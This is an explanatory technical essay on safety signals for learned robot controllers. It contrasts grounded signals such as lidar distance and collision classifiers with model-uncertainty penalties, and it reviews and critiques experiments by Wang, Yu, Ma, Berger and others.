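# Grounding safety objectives in world outcomes rather than internal model signals in learned control systems

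## What is a safety signal, and where does it come from?

A learned control system is a machine whose behaviour comes at least partly from rules that a training program has fitted to data. Warehouse robots, driverless cars, drones and data-centre cooling plants can all be learned control systems. Engineers who want such a machine to avoid harm have to give it, or the people who oversee it, a safety signal, which is a number or flag that a controller, its training process or a monitor uses as an indication of danger. The signal may come from the world, such as a measured distance to a wall or a file of past crashes, or from inside the learned model, such as an estimate of how uncertain its predictions are. Grounding a safety objective in world outcomes means building it on measurements and records of harm, and using the model's internal quantities only where they are connected to those measurements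 or records.

The term used to have a narrower meaning. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses "safety signals" to mean the observable physical quantities that a system has to keep within bounds, such as temperature and pressure in a data centre, angles and torques in a robot, or a vehicle's distance from obstacles. In that sense, every safety signal is a measurement of the world. The wider sense is more useful here because it lets us compare a measured distance with an uncertainty estimate used for the same purpose.

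### A robot crossing a room

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulates a wheeled robot that has to cross a 10 m by 10 m room with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot carries a lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to whatever its light beams hit. At each step the controller receives an observation made up of 37 numbers: 32 lidar distances, two numbers that locate the goal, and three for the robot's own motion.

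The observation contains less information than the state, which is everything that determines what happens next. One scan may show an object two metres to the left but not whether it is moving. This gap between observation and state is called partial observability. Memory helps somewhat. The planner in *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) takes the current lidar scan and four earlier ones as input, so obstacle motion shows up as differences between scans, but anything behind a pillar remains hidden.

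There are two common routes from observation to action. A policy is a learned rule that maps the one directly to the other. The longer route goes through a world model, a learned model that predicts what the system will observe next, given an action, and a planner, a program that tries out action sequences in the model. Wang's planner draws 50 candidate sequences of ten actions each, runs them through the world model, and gives each imagined path a cost:

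cost = (distance from the end of the path to the goal) + λ × (risk along the path)

Wang adds a small penalty for large actions. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest objective value, takes a new observation and plans again. The weight λ sets how much extra distance from the goal is acceptable to avoid one unit of risk. Suppose path A squeezes past an obstacle and ends 2 m from the goal with a risk of 0.5, while path B goes around it and ends 3 m away with a risk of 0.1. At λ = 1 the objective values are 2.5 and 3.1, so the robot takes path A. At λ = 5 they are 4.5 and 3.5, so it takes path B. The formula doesn't define risk, so any safety signal can be used for that term.

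The planner can trade away a cost but must satisfy a constraint. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes constraints on the expected total cost over a run, which allow occasional violations, from constraints that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles.

A state can be unsafe even if no constraint has been broken yet. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The paper therefore separates the constraint set, which contains all states that are not failures, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the machine can avoid failure from then on. To be useful for steering, a safety signal has to rise while the machine can still avoid failure, rather than only on contact.

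Robots that work in this way are mostly research machines. According to *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), learned navigation all the way from lidar to action through a world model remains relatively unexplored. *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (Roth, Frey and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to it, a learned model and a planner running on a four-legged robot that senses the shape of the ground around it with depth cameras. The model predicts five seconds ahead. About seven times a second, the planner compares 2,048 paths by their closeness to the goal and predicted risk of failure.

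### Where the signal acts

A safety signal can enter through training as well as through the planner's cost. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves a policy by trial and reward, the designer can subtract a safety cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. Kushwaha and colleagues describe algorithms that adjust λ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds its safety limit and lowering it once the policy is below that limit. The designer may remove the signal after training because the policy has already learned from it, including from any mistakes in it.

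A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors. It passes along actions that meet its safety test and changes or replaces the rest. Dalal and colleagues built one that learns from logged data how an action changes each safety signal over one time step. When a predicted value would cross its limit, the filter computes the smallest change to the action that keeps the value within the limit. The lidar planner in *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points* uses a cruder module that stops the robot when a collision is imminent and then reverses it.

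A monitor reads the signal but does not change individual actions. It alerts a person or activates a slow, conservative backup controller, an arrangement that Dalal and colleagues describe as common in production systems.

Last comes evaluation before release, where engineers can often do without a stand-in and count the outcomes themselves. Roth and colleagues report that their robot reached its goal in 88% of simulated runs among walls and pillars and in 74% of runs with stairs and ramps. (A success rate lumps collisions together with every other way of not arriving, so it is not quite a safety figure.)

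A signal may be good enough for one of these places but not for another. A human supervisor can probably tolerate a signal that raises a false alarm one time in twenty, but a filter that acts on the same signal will repeatedly stop the robot on an empty floor.

### Three questions to ask of any signal

Most of the confusion about "world" and "model" signals goes away if one asks the following of each.

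- Which harm is it about?
- Which labels trained it or checked it?
- What does it read at run time?

"Labels" here means outcome labels, which are records of whether a defined harm happened. The definition matters because it determines what gets recorded. In Wang's simulator, a collision occurs when the robot comes within five centimetres of an obstacle's edge, so labels based on that rule leave out near misses and frightened pedestrians.

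| Signal | Harm | Labels | Reads at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured distance | contact with an obstacle | none needed to build it | a range sensor |
| Time-to-collision | contact with an obstacle | none needed to build it | distance and how fast it shrinks |
| Classifier trained on collisions | whatever the records count as a collision | past collisions | the robot's state and the proposed action |
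| Ensemble disagreement | none in particular | none, unless someone checks it | predictions of several copies of the model |
| Classifier on a model's internal features | whatever the records count as a failure | past failures | numbers inside the model |

Distance can serve as a safety signal without labels because its link to the harm is geometric. When two objects touch, the distance between them is zero. Time-to-collision, the time until two objects touch, relies on the same geometry but also assumes that both will keep their present motion, which may be false.

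Ensemble disagreement differs from the other signals. It is the spread among the predictions of several models trained on the same data, and it rises whenever those predictions diverge, for any reason. The predictions may differ on how far the wheels slip on a bare floor, which endangers nobody. Its calculation doesn't involve collisions. But if an engineer compares it with a particular robot's collision records and finds that it tracks them well, that link to harm makes it a grounded signal for that robot. A grounded signal is a safety signal whose value someone has measured in the world, or trained or checked against outcome labels.

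The last row of the table shows that the distinction between world and model signals is a matter of degree. The risk estimate of Roth and colleagues comes from a small network whose only input is the internal state of their learned dynamics model. Its input makes it an internal signal, but they trained it on labels that mark which paths ended in failure, which groups it with the collision classifier. Those labels come almost entirely from simulation. A human operator gathered the real robot's data, which covers only safe paths.

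A safety signal based on the world can also depend on the model, because a planner compares possible futures, which sensors can't measure. Inside the planner, Wang's distance signal is the distance the lidar would measure from a position that the world model predicts, with the obstacles frozen where the robot last observed them. The signal therefore seems to require the model to predict where the robot will be, although Wang writes that signals of this sort do not. Such signals do avoid relying on the model's estimate of its own reliability.

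### Checking a signal against labels

The obvious check is accuracy, the share of cases that a signal classifies correctly, and it fails when harm is rare. On flat ground, where Roth and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.042%, their predictor was right 98% of the time and caught about one failure in ten. A flag that never went up would have had a better accuracy. (They suspect that those few failures were glitches of the simulator, which no model could have predicted.)

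AUC avoids the problem by comparing cases in pairs. It is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here are six invented moments from a robot's log.

| Moment | Collision followed? | Distance to nearest obstacle | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.3 m | 0.2 |
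| B | yes | 0.6 m | 0.5 |
| C | no | 0.5 m | 0.1 |
| D | no | 1.4 m | 0.4 |
| E | no | 2.0 m | 0.3 |
| F | no | 3.2 m | 0.6 |

Two dangerous moments and four safe ones make eight pairs. Distance, with nearer counting as more dangerous, ranks A above all four safe moments and B above three of them. It wrongly ranks C above B, perhaps because the robot was creeping along a wall at C. Seven correct pairs out of eight give an AUC of 0.88. Disagreement ranks A above only C, and B above C, D and E. That makes four correct pairs out of eight, an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. An AUC well below 0.5 would mean that the signal tends to rank safe moments as more dangerous than dangerous ones.

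Correlation, the other common check, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If a collision is labeled 1 and no collision 0, the correlation with the label is 0.61 for nearness and exactly 0 for disagreement. Unlike AUC, correlation depends on the spacing of the values as well as their order. Moving F from 3.2 m to 5 m lowers the correlation for nearness to 0.52, although the robot is in no more danger than before and the AUC has not changed.

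Both figures also depend on which cases are in the batch. Without C, distance scores a perfect 1 and disagreement drops to 0.33, so a test set that lacks cases like C makes a distance signal look better than it is. Once a planner acts on a signal, the robot visits different places, so a score from the old log may no longer apply.

### "World feedback" and the argument for grounding

The phrase "world feedback" comes from "RLxF: RL from World Feedback", a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which lists it under Shao-Hua Sun and Xingyou Song and dates it 10 July. The title plays on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards what they prefer. The workshop abstract argues that relying on human signals alone limits scale, objectivity and the range of tasks, and that many goals,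 including energy efficiency, system health and safety metrics, show up directly in measurable interactions with the environment. The organisers acknowledge that such feedback can be noisy, delayed and only partly observed, and the workshop's home page describes using it "alongside or beyond human feedback".

The workshop's organisers contrast the world with human judgement. Wang, in a paper the workshop accepted, contrasts the world with the model's internals. This second contrast needs its own defence, because showing that human ratings are slow and subjective doesn't show that ensemble disagreement predicts collisions poorly. In general form, the defence has four premises.

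1. A model's uncertainty and the danger of a situation are different quantities, and ordinary training does nothing to make them rise and fall together.
2. A controller that acts on a signal moves towards whatever the signal rates as safe, so a signal that misses the harm can lead the controller into it.
3. A measurement of the hazard itself, or a predictor trained on records of the harm, does rise as the harm approaches.
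4. Engineers can obtain such measurements or records early enough, and cheaply enough, to use them.

If all four hold, grounded signals should be the default, and a signal from inside the model should pass a check against outcome labels before anything depends on it.

The premise about uncertainty and danger is modest. At minimum, Wang requires that collisions be no more likely where an uncertainty signal is low than they are overall, and notes that no general result guarantees this. A particular model in a particular building may still meet the requirement. Wang also limits the claim to settings with partial observability and sharply bounded harms, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better elsewhere. The premise about controllers has support from at least one experiment, in Wang's simulated room, where a penalty on uncertainty raised the collision rate.

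I would expect most of the trouble in the other two.

An accurate measurement can still reveal danger too late. A drone heading for an obstacle, for example, has a distance reading that looks safe until shortly before impact. Records are also scarcest for the most harmful failures, because collecting them requires those failures to happen. Roth and colleagues could collect theirs from ten thousand simulated robots at a time, but it remains unclear how well simulated failures represent real ones.

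## What does a model's uncertainty tell us about danger?

A model's uncertainty is an estimate of how far off its predictions may be. Engineers have good reason to monitor it, because a planner, or a policy trained inside a model, searches for actions that score well there, and some score well only because the model's predictions about them are wrong. A penalty on uncertainty steers the search away from actions where such errors are likely. It does not necessarily keep a robot away from walls, though Wang describes using the same uncertainty estimate for both purposes as default practice.

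### Three ways to compute it

A prediction can be unreliable because the world is random or because the model has seen too little data. A robot's wheels may slip on one run and grip on the next, and no amount of data will let the model predict which will happen. Uncertainty from too little data, called epistemic uncertainty, shrinks as data accumulate.

Learned variance is meant mainly to capture randomness. The network outputs a variance with each prediction, and training adjusts that variance to match the network's errors on its training data.

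Ensemble disagreement is meant to measure lack of knowledge. The copies of the network start training from different random values. Training brings their predictions together where data are plentiful but leaves them further apart where data are scarce. The two measures can be combined into the ensemble variance, which is the average of the copies' own variances plus the variance of their predictions. Suppose three copies predict that a robot will end up 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m from a wall, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Their own variances average 0.01 m², the variance of the three predictions is about 0.0067 m², and the square root of the sum is about 0.13 m.

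Dropout needs only one network. The program switches off a random selection of the network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this with other selections. The spread of the predictions serves as the estimate of uncertainty.

### From uncertainty to a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used uncertainty to train policies entirely from recorded data, without any trials in the world. Their program fits an ensemble to the records and lets a policy practise inside it, with a changed reward:

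penalised reward = reward − λ × u(state, action)

Here u is the uncertainty and λ sets its weight. The method comes with a theorem about return, the total reward over a run with later rewards counting for less.

1. The gap between the return in the model and the return in the world is a sum of one-step errors. Each of them is the difference in value between the next state that the model predicts and the one that really follows.
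2. That difference is at most a constant c times the distance between the predicted and the true probabilities of the next state.
3. Assume that u is at least as large as this distance everywhere, and set λ to c times the discount factor. The penalised return in the model can then never exceed the true return.
4. A policy that maximises the penalised return therefore satisfies, for every alternative policy π:

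true return of the learned policy ≥ true return of π − 2λ × (total u along π's path in the model)

The factor of 2 appears because π pays the penalty once and the model may underrate π by the same amount again.

The theorem limits how much return a policy can lose to model error, but not the chance that the policy breaks a physical constraint. For example, if the reward is one point per metre, minus 50 points per collision, a policy that covers 1,000 m with two collisions has the same return as one that covers 900 m with none, so a bound on return can't distinguish them. Making the collision penalty much larger doesn't remove the problem, because c grows with the largest possible reward or penalty, and the bound becomes looser as c grows.

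The assumption in step 3 also can't be guaranteed in practice, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Yu and colleagues instead use the largest learned spread among the copies, acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee, and choose λ by trial and error.

### Does the penalty track model error?

In their experiments the penalty often helped a great deal. They compared average returns on four tasks with simulated bodies.

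| Task | Learned-variance penalty | Disagreement penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running, mixed data | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 |
| Walker, mixed data | 1,916 | 1,924 | 1,421 |
| Cheetah jumping, data from running | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 |
| Ant running at an angle, data from running straight | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 |

The last two tasks call for movements that the records lack, and on these tasks the policies worked only with the penalty. The average return for jumping without a penalty means little, however, because the runs varied so much (the standard deviation was 5,625). On the first task, the penalty made no difference. All of these figures are returns for moving well, and none is a count of falls or damage.

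The penalty may not even have worked by correcting model error. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which eliminated model error and so made the uncertainty penalty zero. Scores fell by more than four-fifths on five of nine datasets, although by the usual account the policies should have done at least as well as before.

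Sims and colleagues base their explanation on the short practice runs that these methods use to stop errors from building up. Some states come up only at the last step of a practice run. Training relies on an estimate of their value, but the policy never acts from them, so nothing corrects an estimate that is too high, and the policy learns to head for those states. They tend to lie far from the recorded data, where uncertainty is also high, so the penalty on uncertainty happens to steer the policy away from them. In a toy world, Sims and colleagues restored learning by correcting the values of 0.4% of the states. They accept that model error is a separate problem, and that it may matter more outside the standard benchmarks, because learned models are very accurate on those benchmarks.

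Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested six penalties more directly by comparing them with the model's true error. They trained policies inside a learned model without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their paths in the simulator to see where each step would have led. In the example they plot, from a one-legged hopper, ensemble variance followed the true error most closely.

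Averaged over all the datasets, this penalty's correlation with the error was no longer the highest. On the hopper, its rank correlation (which compares only the order of the values) was 0.77, against 0.79 for its square root and 0.73 for the penalty of Yu and colleagues. On the cheetah, all three were close to 0.6. Two other penalties, which depend on finer details of the predicted probabilities, had much weaker correlations, and one of them was unrelated to the error on the cheetah.

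Lu and colleagues also measured how well each penalty identified the tenth of steps with the largest errors. Ensemble variance did this with an AUC of 0.90, but it was only moderately good at identifying steps far from the training data, with an AUC of 0.78. When they tuned the whole method for each of twelve datasets, the best penalty weight, λ, ranged from 0.21 to 39, partly because the best type of penalty and number of copies also changed. A weight that works well for one robot is therefore probably a poor guide to the right weight for another.

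An AUC of 0.90 is good, and it is fair evidence that uncertainty signals model error. But the positive cases in that test were large prediction errors, not collisions.

### Two paths

Suppose a robot can take either of two equally long paths to its goal. Path A runs along a wall the robot has passed many times. It clears the wall by 0.05 m, and the predicted position has a spread of 0.02 m. Path B crosses a floor the robot has never visited, so the spread is 0.30 m, but the nearest obstacle is 2 m away. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of contact depends on the ratio of clearance to spread.

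| Path | Clearance | Spread | Clearance ÷ spread | Chance of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, along the wall | 0.05 m | 0.02 m | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| B, open floor | 2 m | 0.30 m | 6.7 | practically zero |
| B, with an obstacle nearby | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 1 | 16% |

The uncertainty penalty is 0.02λ for path A and 0.30λ for path B, so a planner using it picks A, the only one of the two with a real chance of contact. A larger λ increases the difference between the two penalties. In the simulated room, collisions rose from 26% to 34% under such a penalty. Wang gives a similar explanation for this rise, that the planner moved towards places that were predictable but not necessarily safe.

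With an obstacle 0.30 m from path B, as in the last row, the penalty still picks A, which is now the safer path. A rule that prefers the larger clearance would pick B, where the risk is about 25 times as high. Risk depends on clearance relative to uncertainty, so neither number is enough by itself. Uncertainty alone is most misleading in buildings where the familiar routes are also the tight ones, while clearance alone is most misleading where the robot's position is hard to predict.

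### Adding uncertainty to a predicted cost

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep both numbers. They start from a cost that stands for the harm, such as a robot's speed or the skidding of a car's wheels, and set a limit C on its expected total over a run. The planner has to meet that limit with the uncertainty added on top:

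total of (predicted cost + κ × uncertainty) ≤ C

The derivation follows *MOPO* but replaces the reward with a cost, so the bound applies to the quantity that engineers want to limit. If the uncertainty term is everywhere at least as large as the effect of the model's error, any policy that keeps the cost plus this term within the limit in the model also keeps the true cost within the limit in the world. The limit applies to the expected total, so individual runs can still exceed it.

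For small worlds with a finite list of states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that a suitable uncertainty term exists:

u = √( |S| / (8n) × ln(4|S||A| / δ) )

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is how often the program has tried this action in this state, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. It is a demanding formula. Take a grid of 64 squares with four possible actions, and let δ be 5%. After 100 tries u is still 0.89, on a scale that ends at 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 tries of every action in every square. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of this size may rule out every policy, so in practice they use a rougher estimate of uncertainty and let the weight κ vary.

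The true cost comes in at this point. After each episode the program compares the cost that the robot really incurred with the limit and adjusts the weight:

new κ = old κ + α × (true cost − C)

The constant α sets the size of the adjustment. The rule works like the λ rules that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, but it changes the weight on uncertainty.

In 100 simulated grid worlds, the adaptive version never broke the limit during training, while every fixed κ tested did. Little of this success can be credited to the theorem, because the program used the rougher estimate. On a simulated cheetah with a speed limit, the method broke the limit in fewer than two of 100 training episodes. The rival methods, which learn without a model, needed ten times as many steps to reach comparable returns and broke the limit in 108 to 378 of about 1,000 episodes. At an equal number of steps, they had no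 violations, but only because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit.

The method did less well on a car-racing task with camera images, where the limit was zero skidding. It violated that limit in about 93 of 200 episodes. One competing method violated it in 101 and barely learned to drive.

The feedback corrects the size of the penalty but not which paths it penalizes most. In the open-floor example, a planner that uses only the single most likely position predicts no contact on either path, so the totals are 0.02κ for A and 0.30κ for B. If the robot takes A and scrapes the wall, κ rises, and B's penalty grows more than A's. The robot would keep to the wall until κ was so large that even A exceeded the limit. A planner that samples many possible positions and counts the contacts among them avoids this if the spread of its samples is right, because its prediction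 already accounts for clearance relative to spread.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose that on path A every copy of the model places the robot 0.04 m further from the wall than it really is. An error that all the copies share doesn't change how much they disagree, so the spread stays at 0.02 m and can't reveal the error. The true clearance is only 0.01 m, half the spread, and the chance of contact is 31% instead of 0.6%.

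In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) looked for errors of this kind in latent dynamics models. These are world models that compress camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how it will change. They studied the recurrent state space model, which is the core of Dreamer, a widely used family of learning programs. Many methods assume that ensemble disagreement works as well in latent dynamics models as in models that predict joint angles and speeds directly. Berger and colleagues count a safety filter among these methods. Filters that use uncertainty have also had successes.

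They trained two variants of the model on four simulated tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, and running or hopping with three different bodies), five times each, and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. For every trained model, they chose the ten starting points where the ensemble's predictions disagreed least and the ten where they disagreed most. The model then predicted 50 steps ahead from each starting point without receiving any new images. An extra network translated the latent states back into body positions, and the simulator carried out the same actions, so they could compare the predicted body with the true one at each step.

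The position error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar starts. From unfamiliar ones, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, even as the predictions kept getting worse. The models also overestimated the reward along these predicted paths, and a planner would exploit errors in that direction.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a pull towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well. For example, a model that starts from a stumble might predict a return to a normal stride. Each step of that stride resembles the training data, so the copies make similar predictions even though the real robot has fallen. For comparison, Berger and colleagues also ran a model of joint angles and speeds. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty was high, as users of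 ensembles expect. Lu and colleagues got their good results with models of this sort.

The evidence for the attractor is weaker than that for the gap between error and disagreement. It rests on two-dimensional pictures of how the latent state moves, and Berger and colleagues call that part of their analysis qualitative. They suspect the cause is how these models learn their latent states, in which case better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it.

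When the model updated its latent state from a new image at every step, its predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and its initial error from unfamiliar starts shrank. A planner can't correct its predictions this way because it has no images of the futures it compares.

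## What happened when both kinds of signal were tried in the same planner?

Wang's experiment in the simulated room compares the two kinds of signal directly, because it keeps the planner the same and changes only the risk term in the cost function. It is the main evidence that penalizing uncertainty can make a robot less safe, and much of the case for grounding depends on it.

### The set-up

Every episode starts with the twelve round obstacles in random positions, with radii between 0.3 and 0.8 m. The moving ones travel at up to 0.6 m/s and bounce off the walls. The goal is a disc with a 0.5 m radius, at least 4 m from the start. The lidar has a range of 5 m and an error of about 2 cm. An episode ends when the robot hits something, reaches the goal or has taken 200 steps. The robot gains 5 points for reaching the goal and loses 5 for a collision. At every step it also receives a small penalty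 for its distance from the goal and for large actions.

Wang trained four world models on the same recorded episodes. The first, a residual model, adds a learned correction to a standard formula for how a vehicle moves. The second, a purely learned model, replaces the formula with a network. The third is a recurrent state space model, the type in which Berger and colleagues found that disagreement stayed low while errors grew. The fourth is an ensemble of three residual models, whose predictions the planner averages.

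The planner's cost is still the distance to the goal plus λ times the risk, and its penalty for large actions is 0.01 times the sum of their squares.

### Better predictions did not mean better driving

Before comparing signals, Wang compared the models, apparently with no risk term in the cost function. Each model drove 200 episodes, in four runs of 50.

| World model | Prediction error, ten steps ahead | Average reward | Collisions | Goal reached |
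|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state space | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% | 78% |
| Ensemble | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% | 52% |
| Residual | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% | 72% |
| Purely learned | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% | 76% |

The most accurate model had half the error of the least accurate one but drove about as well. The ensemble was the second most accurate but drove by far the worst. Training the purely learned model on 400 episodes instead of 25 reduced its error from 3.42 to 1.01, but its collision rate only fell from 16% to 14%. Wang found similar patterns with four other planners and with a picture-like map in place of the lidar readings.

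The claim that three of the models planned equally well depends on an equivalence test, which checks whether two average rewards differ by less than a chosen margin. The margin was one point, which is generous because the average reward would fall by exactly that much if one episode in ten ended in a collision instead of at the goal. The figures in the table imply that the small deductions add up to about 5.2 points per episode for all four models, so the differences in reward come almost entirely from how the episodes ended. Models with collision rates of 12% and 18% can therefore count as equivalent.

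For that pair, Wang reports a p-value of 0.042 (the probability of evidence at least this strong if the claim were false). If the two sets of episodes are independent, the published averages and intervals give a p-value of about 0.11, which would fail the test. A paired analysis might explain the difference, but the paper describes pairing only for the comparison of risk signals.

Another reason a better model might not prevent collisions here is that the cost at λ = 0 contains no term for obstacles. Even with a perfect world model, the planner could drive straight through them, because a path through an obstacle has no higher cost than a path around it. If the reported error covers the whole observation, as the training error does, then 32 of the 37 numbers it covers are lidar distances that this cost ignores.

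### Objective mismatch

The gap between prediction and planning is called objective mismatch. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that training makes a model accurate on its data, while the planner needs accuracy where it affects the choice of action. They took a model that balanced a pole on a cart with a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The changes they found reduced the reward to 98 and slightly improved the model's prediction score.

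*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026; a different Wang) tested which model errors make a planner fail. In its grid world, a simulated agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The state has twelve numbers, six of which are irrelevant to the task. Two of the models had total errors within 1% of each other. The one with errors only in the irrelevant numbers reached the goal in 97% of runs, while the one with most of its error in the relevant numbers reached it in 37%. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers. Part of this follows from the design, since the planner read only the relevant numbers and 48 of the models had artificial noise, but the experiment shows very clearly that the effect of an error depends on whether the planner uses the number it falls in. In the navigation room at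 λ = 0, the position of an obstacle corresponds to one of the irrelevant numbers.

Results with learned models point the same way.

- Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three trained versions of a world model whose one-step errors spanned a sevenfold range. The more accurate versions did better at reaching nearby goals. With distant goals, the two most accurate ended up farther away than random actions would have taken them. (Singh trained with a single random seed, so the order might change in a repeat.)
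- In *DDP-WM* (2026), a stripped-down model got 427 pixels wrong on a pushing task, against 361 for the full one, yet it succeeded in 62% of attempts instead of 98%.
- *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compared two versions of a model after bringing their five-step errors to similar levels. They did equally well on one task and differed on three, though only slightly on one of those.

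Planning still suffers when a model's predictions are inaccurate enough. In the same work on transition geometry, setting one scaling factor in the model to zero raised the five-step error and lowered planning success in all nine settings. The more cautious conclusion is that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe, as Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works.

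Wang offers a different explanation, which is that many errors are common to all the candidate paths. Suppose two paths really cost 2 and 3, and the model overestimates both by 5. The planner compares 7 with 8 and still picks the right one. Only the uneven part of the error can change the order. Wang sketches a bound on how often the planner ranks two candidates wrongly:

chance of a wrong order ≤ (K(K − 1) / 2) × 2 × MSE / ((1 + CMR²) × Δ²)

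In the bound, K is the number of candidates, MSE is the squared prediction error, CMR is the ratio of shared to uneven error, and Δ is the difference in true cost between the two most similar candidates. The idea is sound, but the bound is too loose to explain much. With 50 candidates there are 1,225 pairs. Wang also measured CMR on a second task, balancing a pendulum whose damping the controller can't observe. For the better model on that task, the bound drops below 1 only if every pair of candidates differs in cost by at least 6.5 units.

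The two pendulum models' errors differed eightfold, but their rewards hardly differed. Shared error can't fully explain this if squared error splits into a shared and an uneven part, as the definition of CMR implies, because the uneven parts still differ more than fourfold (0.045 against 0.197). The pendulum test also only failed to find a difference in reward, which is weaker than showing that the rewards were equivalent.

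Two attempts to train a model to rank paths correctly also failed. In one, the model learned to predict the same future for every action. In the other, its error rose from 0.037 to 0.315, and the action it ranked highest still differed from the best one 94% of the time. Wang blames errors that all candidates share. This is odd because, by the argument above, shared errors do not change the ranking.

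### The four risk terms

Wang then put four definitions of risk into the cost in turn.

The ensemble's uncertainty is the spread of its three predicted states around their mean, averaged over the ten steps of the path. For a single model, it is the spread of 20 dropout predictions, each made with a tenth of the units turned off. A constant then rescales the result to the size of the episode reward. Raising or lowering that constant by half didn't change the pattern.

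The classifier is a small network g that estimates the probability that the next step ends in a collision, given the robot's state and the proposed action. A path's risk is the sum of g over its steps. The network learned from about 50,000 state-action pairs, each labeled by whether a collision followed.

The **time-to-collision** risk is −T, where T is the first step at which any lidar distance along the path drops below 0.4 m, or 10 if none does. Unlike the usual definition, this one does not use the obstacles' speeds.

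**Minimum lidar distance.** The risk is −d, where d is the smallest lidar distance anywhere along the path.

The last two terms both use predicted robot positions but assume that obstacles stay still, and one planning step appears to last a second. A fast obstacle could therefore travel 6 m while the plan treats it as stationary. Replanning at every step keeps this error manageable, because the obstacle moves at most 0.6 m before the next scan.

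For every weight and every signal, the robot faced the same 200 combinations of start, goal and obstacles. These are the collision rates.

| | Uncertainty | Classifier | Time-to-collision | Minimum lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| λ = 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| λ = 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| AUC against collisions | 0.60 | 0.97 | not reported | 1.00 |

The grounded signals also added little computation time. An episode took 1.0 seconds to compute without a risk term, 1.05 with either lidar-based term and 1.1 with the classifier, compared with 1.4 for ensemble disagreement and 4.2 for the dropout version.

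### Wang's explanation

According to Wang, uncertainty is high where data are sparse or the lidar picture is ambiguous, while collision risk is high at the edge of an obstacle, where a small change in the action decides whether the robot hits it. Once the robot has observed an obstacle and can track it, the model predicts the area around it well, so uncertainty there can be low. A penalty on uncertainty would then draw the planner into narrow gaps.

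To support this, Wang computed the correlation between uncertainty and nearness to an obstacle across about 50,000 states the robot visited. The correlation was 0.108 overall, 0.04 with no obstacle within 1.5 m, 0.21 near fixed obstacles, and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang bases the diagnosis on the last figure, arguing that moving obstacles are the main cause of the collisions.

Wang draws three principles. Risk should be estimated from outcomes observed in the world. Any other signal should first be shown to track those outcomes, and Wang proposes a test with thresholds for this. Where no direct measurement is available, a small model trained on past outcomes should be used instead. Wang extends all three principles to language models, but lists camera-based perception as untested.

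The paper also claims that the effect disappears if any one of three conditions is removed: lidar-only sensing, a hard collision boundary or moving obstacles. It cites its robustness studies as support, but none of them tests this. They vary the planner, the data and the model to compare prediction error with planning, while the comparison of risk signals uses only one planner in one room.

### What could each signal know?

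The correlations only weakly support the explanation. A correlation of −0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in uncertainty, and the paper doesn't break collisions down by obstacle type, so we can't tell whether moving obstacles cause most of them. The definition of nearness is also inconsistent. Nearness is minus the lidar distance, so it can never be positive, yet the "near" regions are those where it exceeds 0.8.

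Overall, the signal was slightly higher in dangerous states (correlation 0.108, AUC 0.60). Wang's description of uncertainty as "anti-correlated with safety" fits the change in the collision rate under the penalty better than it fits the signal.

I think the larger problem is that none of the ensemble's inputs describes an obstacle. According to the appendix that describes the models, each member of the ensemble takes nine numbers, six for the robot's own position and motion and three for its action, and predicts the robot's next position and motion. The obstacles are in new places every episode, and they don't affect how the robot moves until it hits one, which ends the episode. Low disagreement in the ensemble therefore can't be the result of an obstacle being easy to track. The residual and purely learned models have the same inputs, so the recurrent model is the only one of the four whose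 uncertainty could respond to obstacles.

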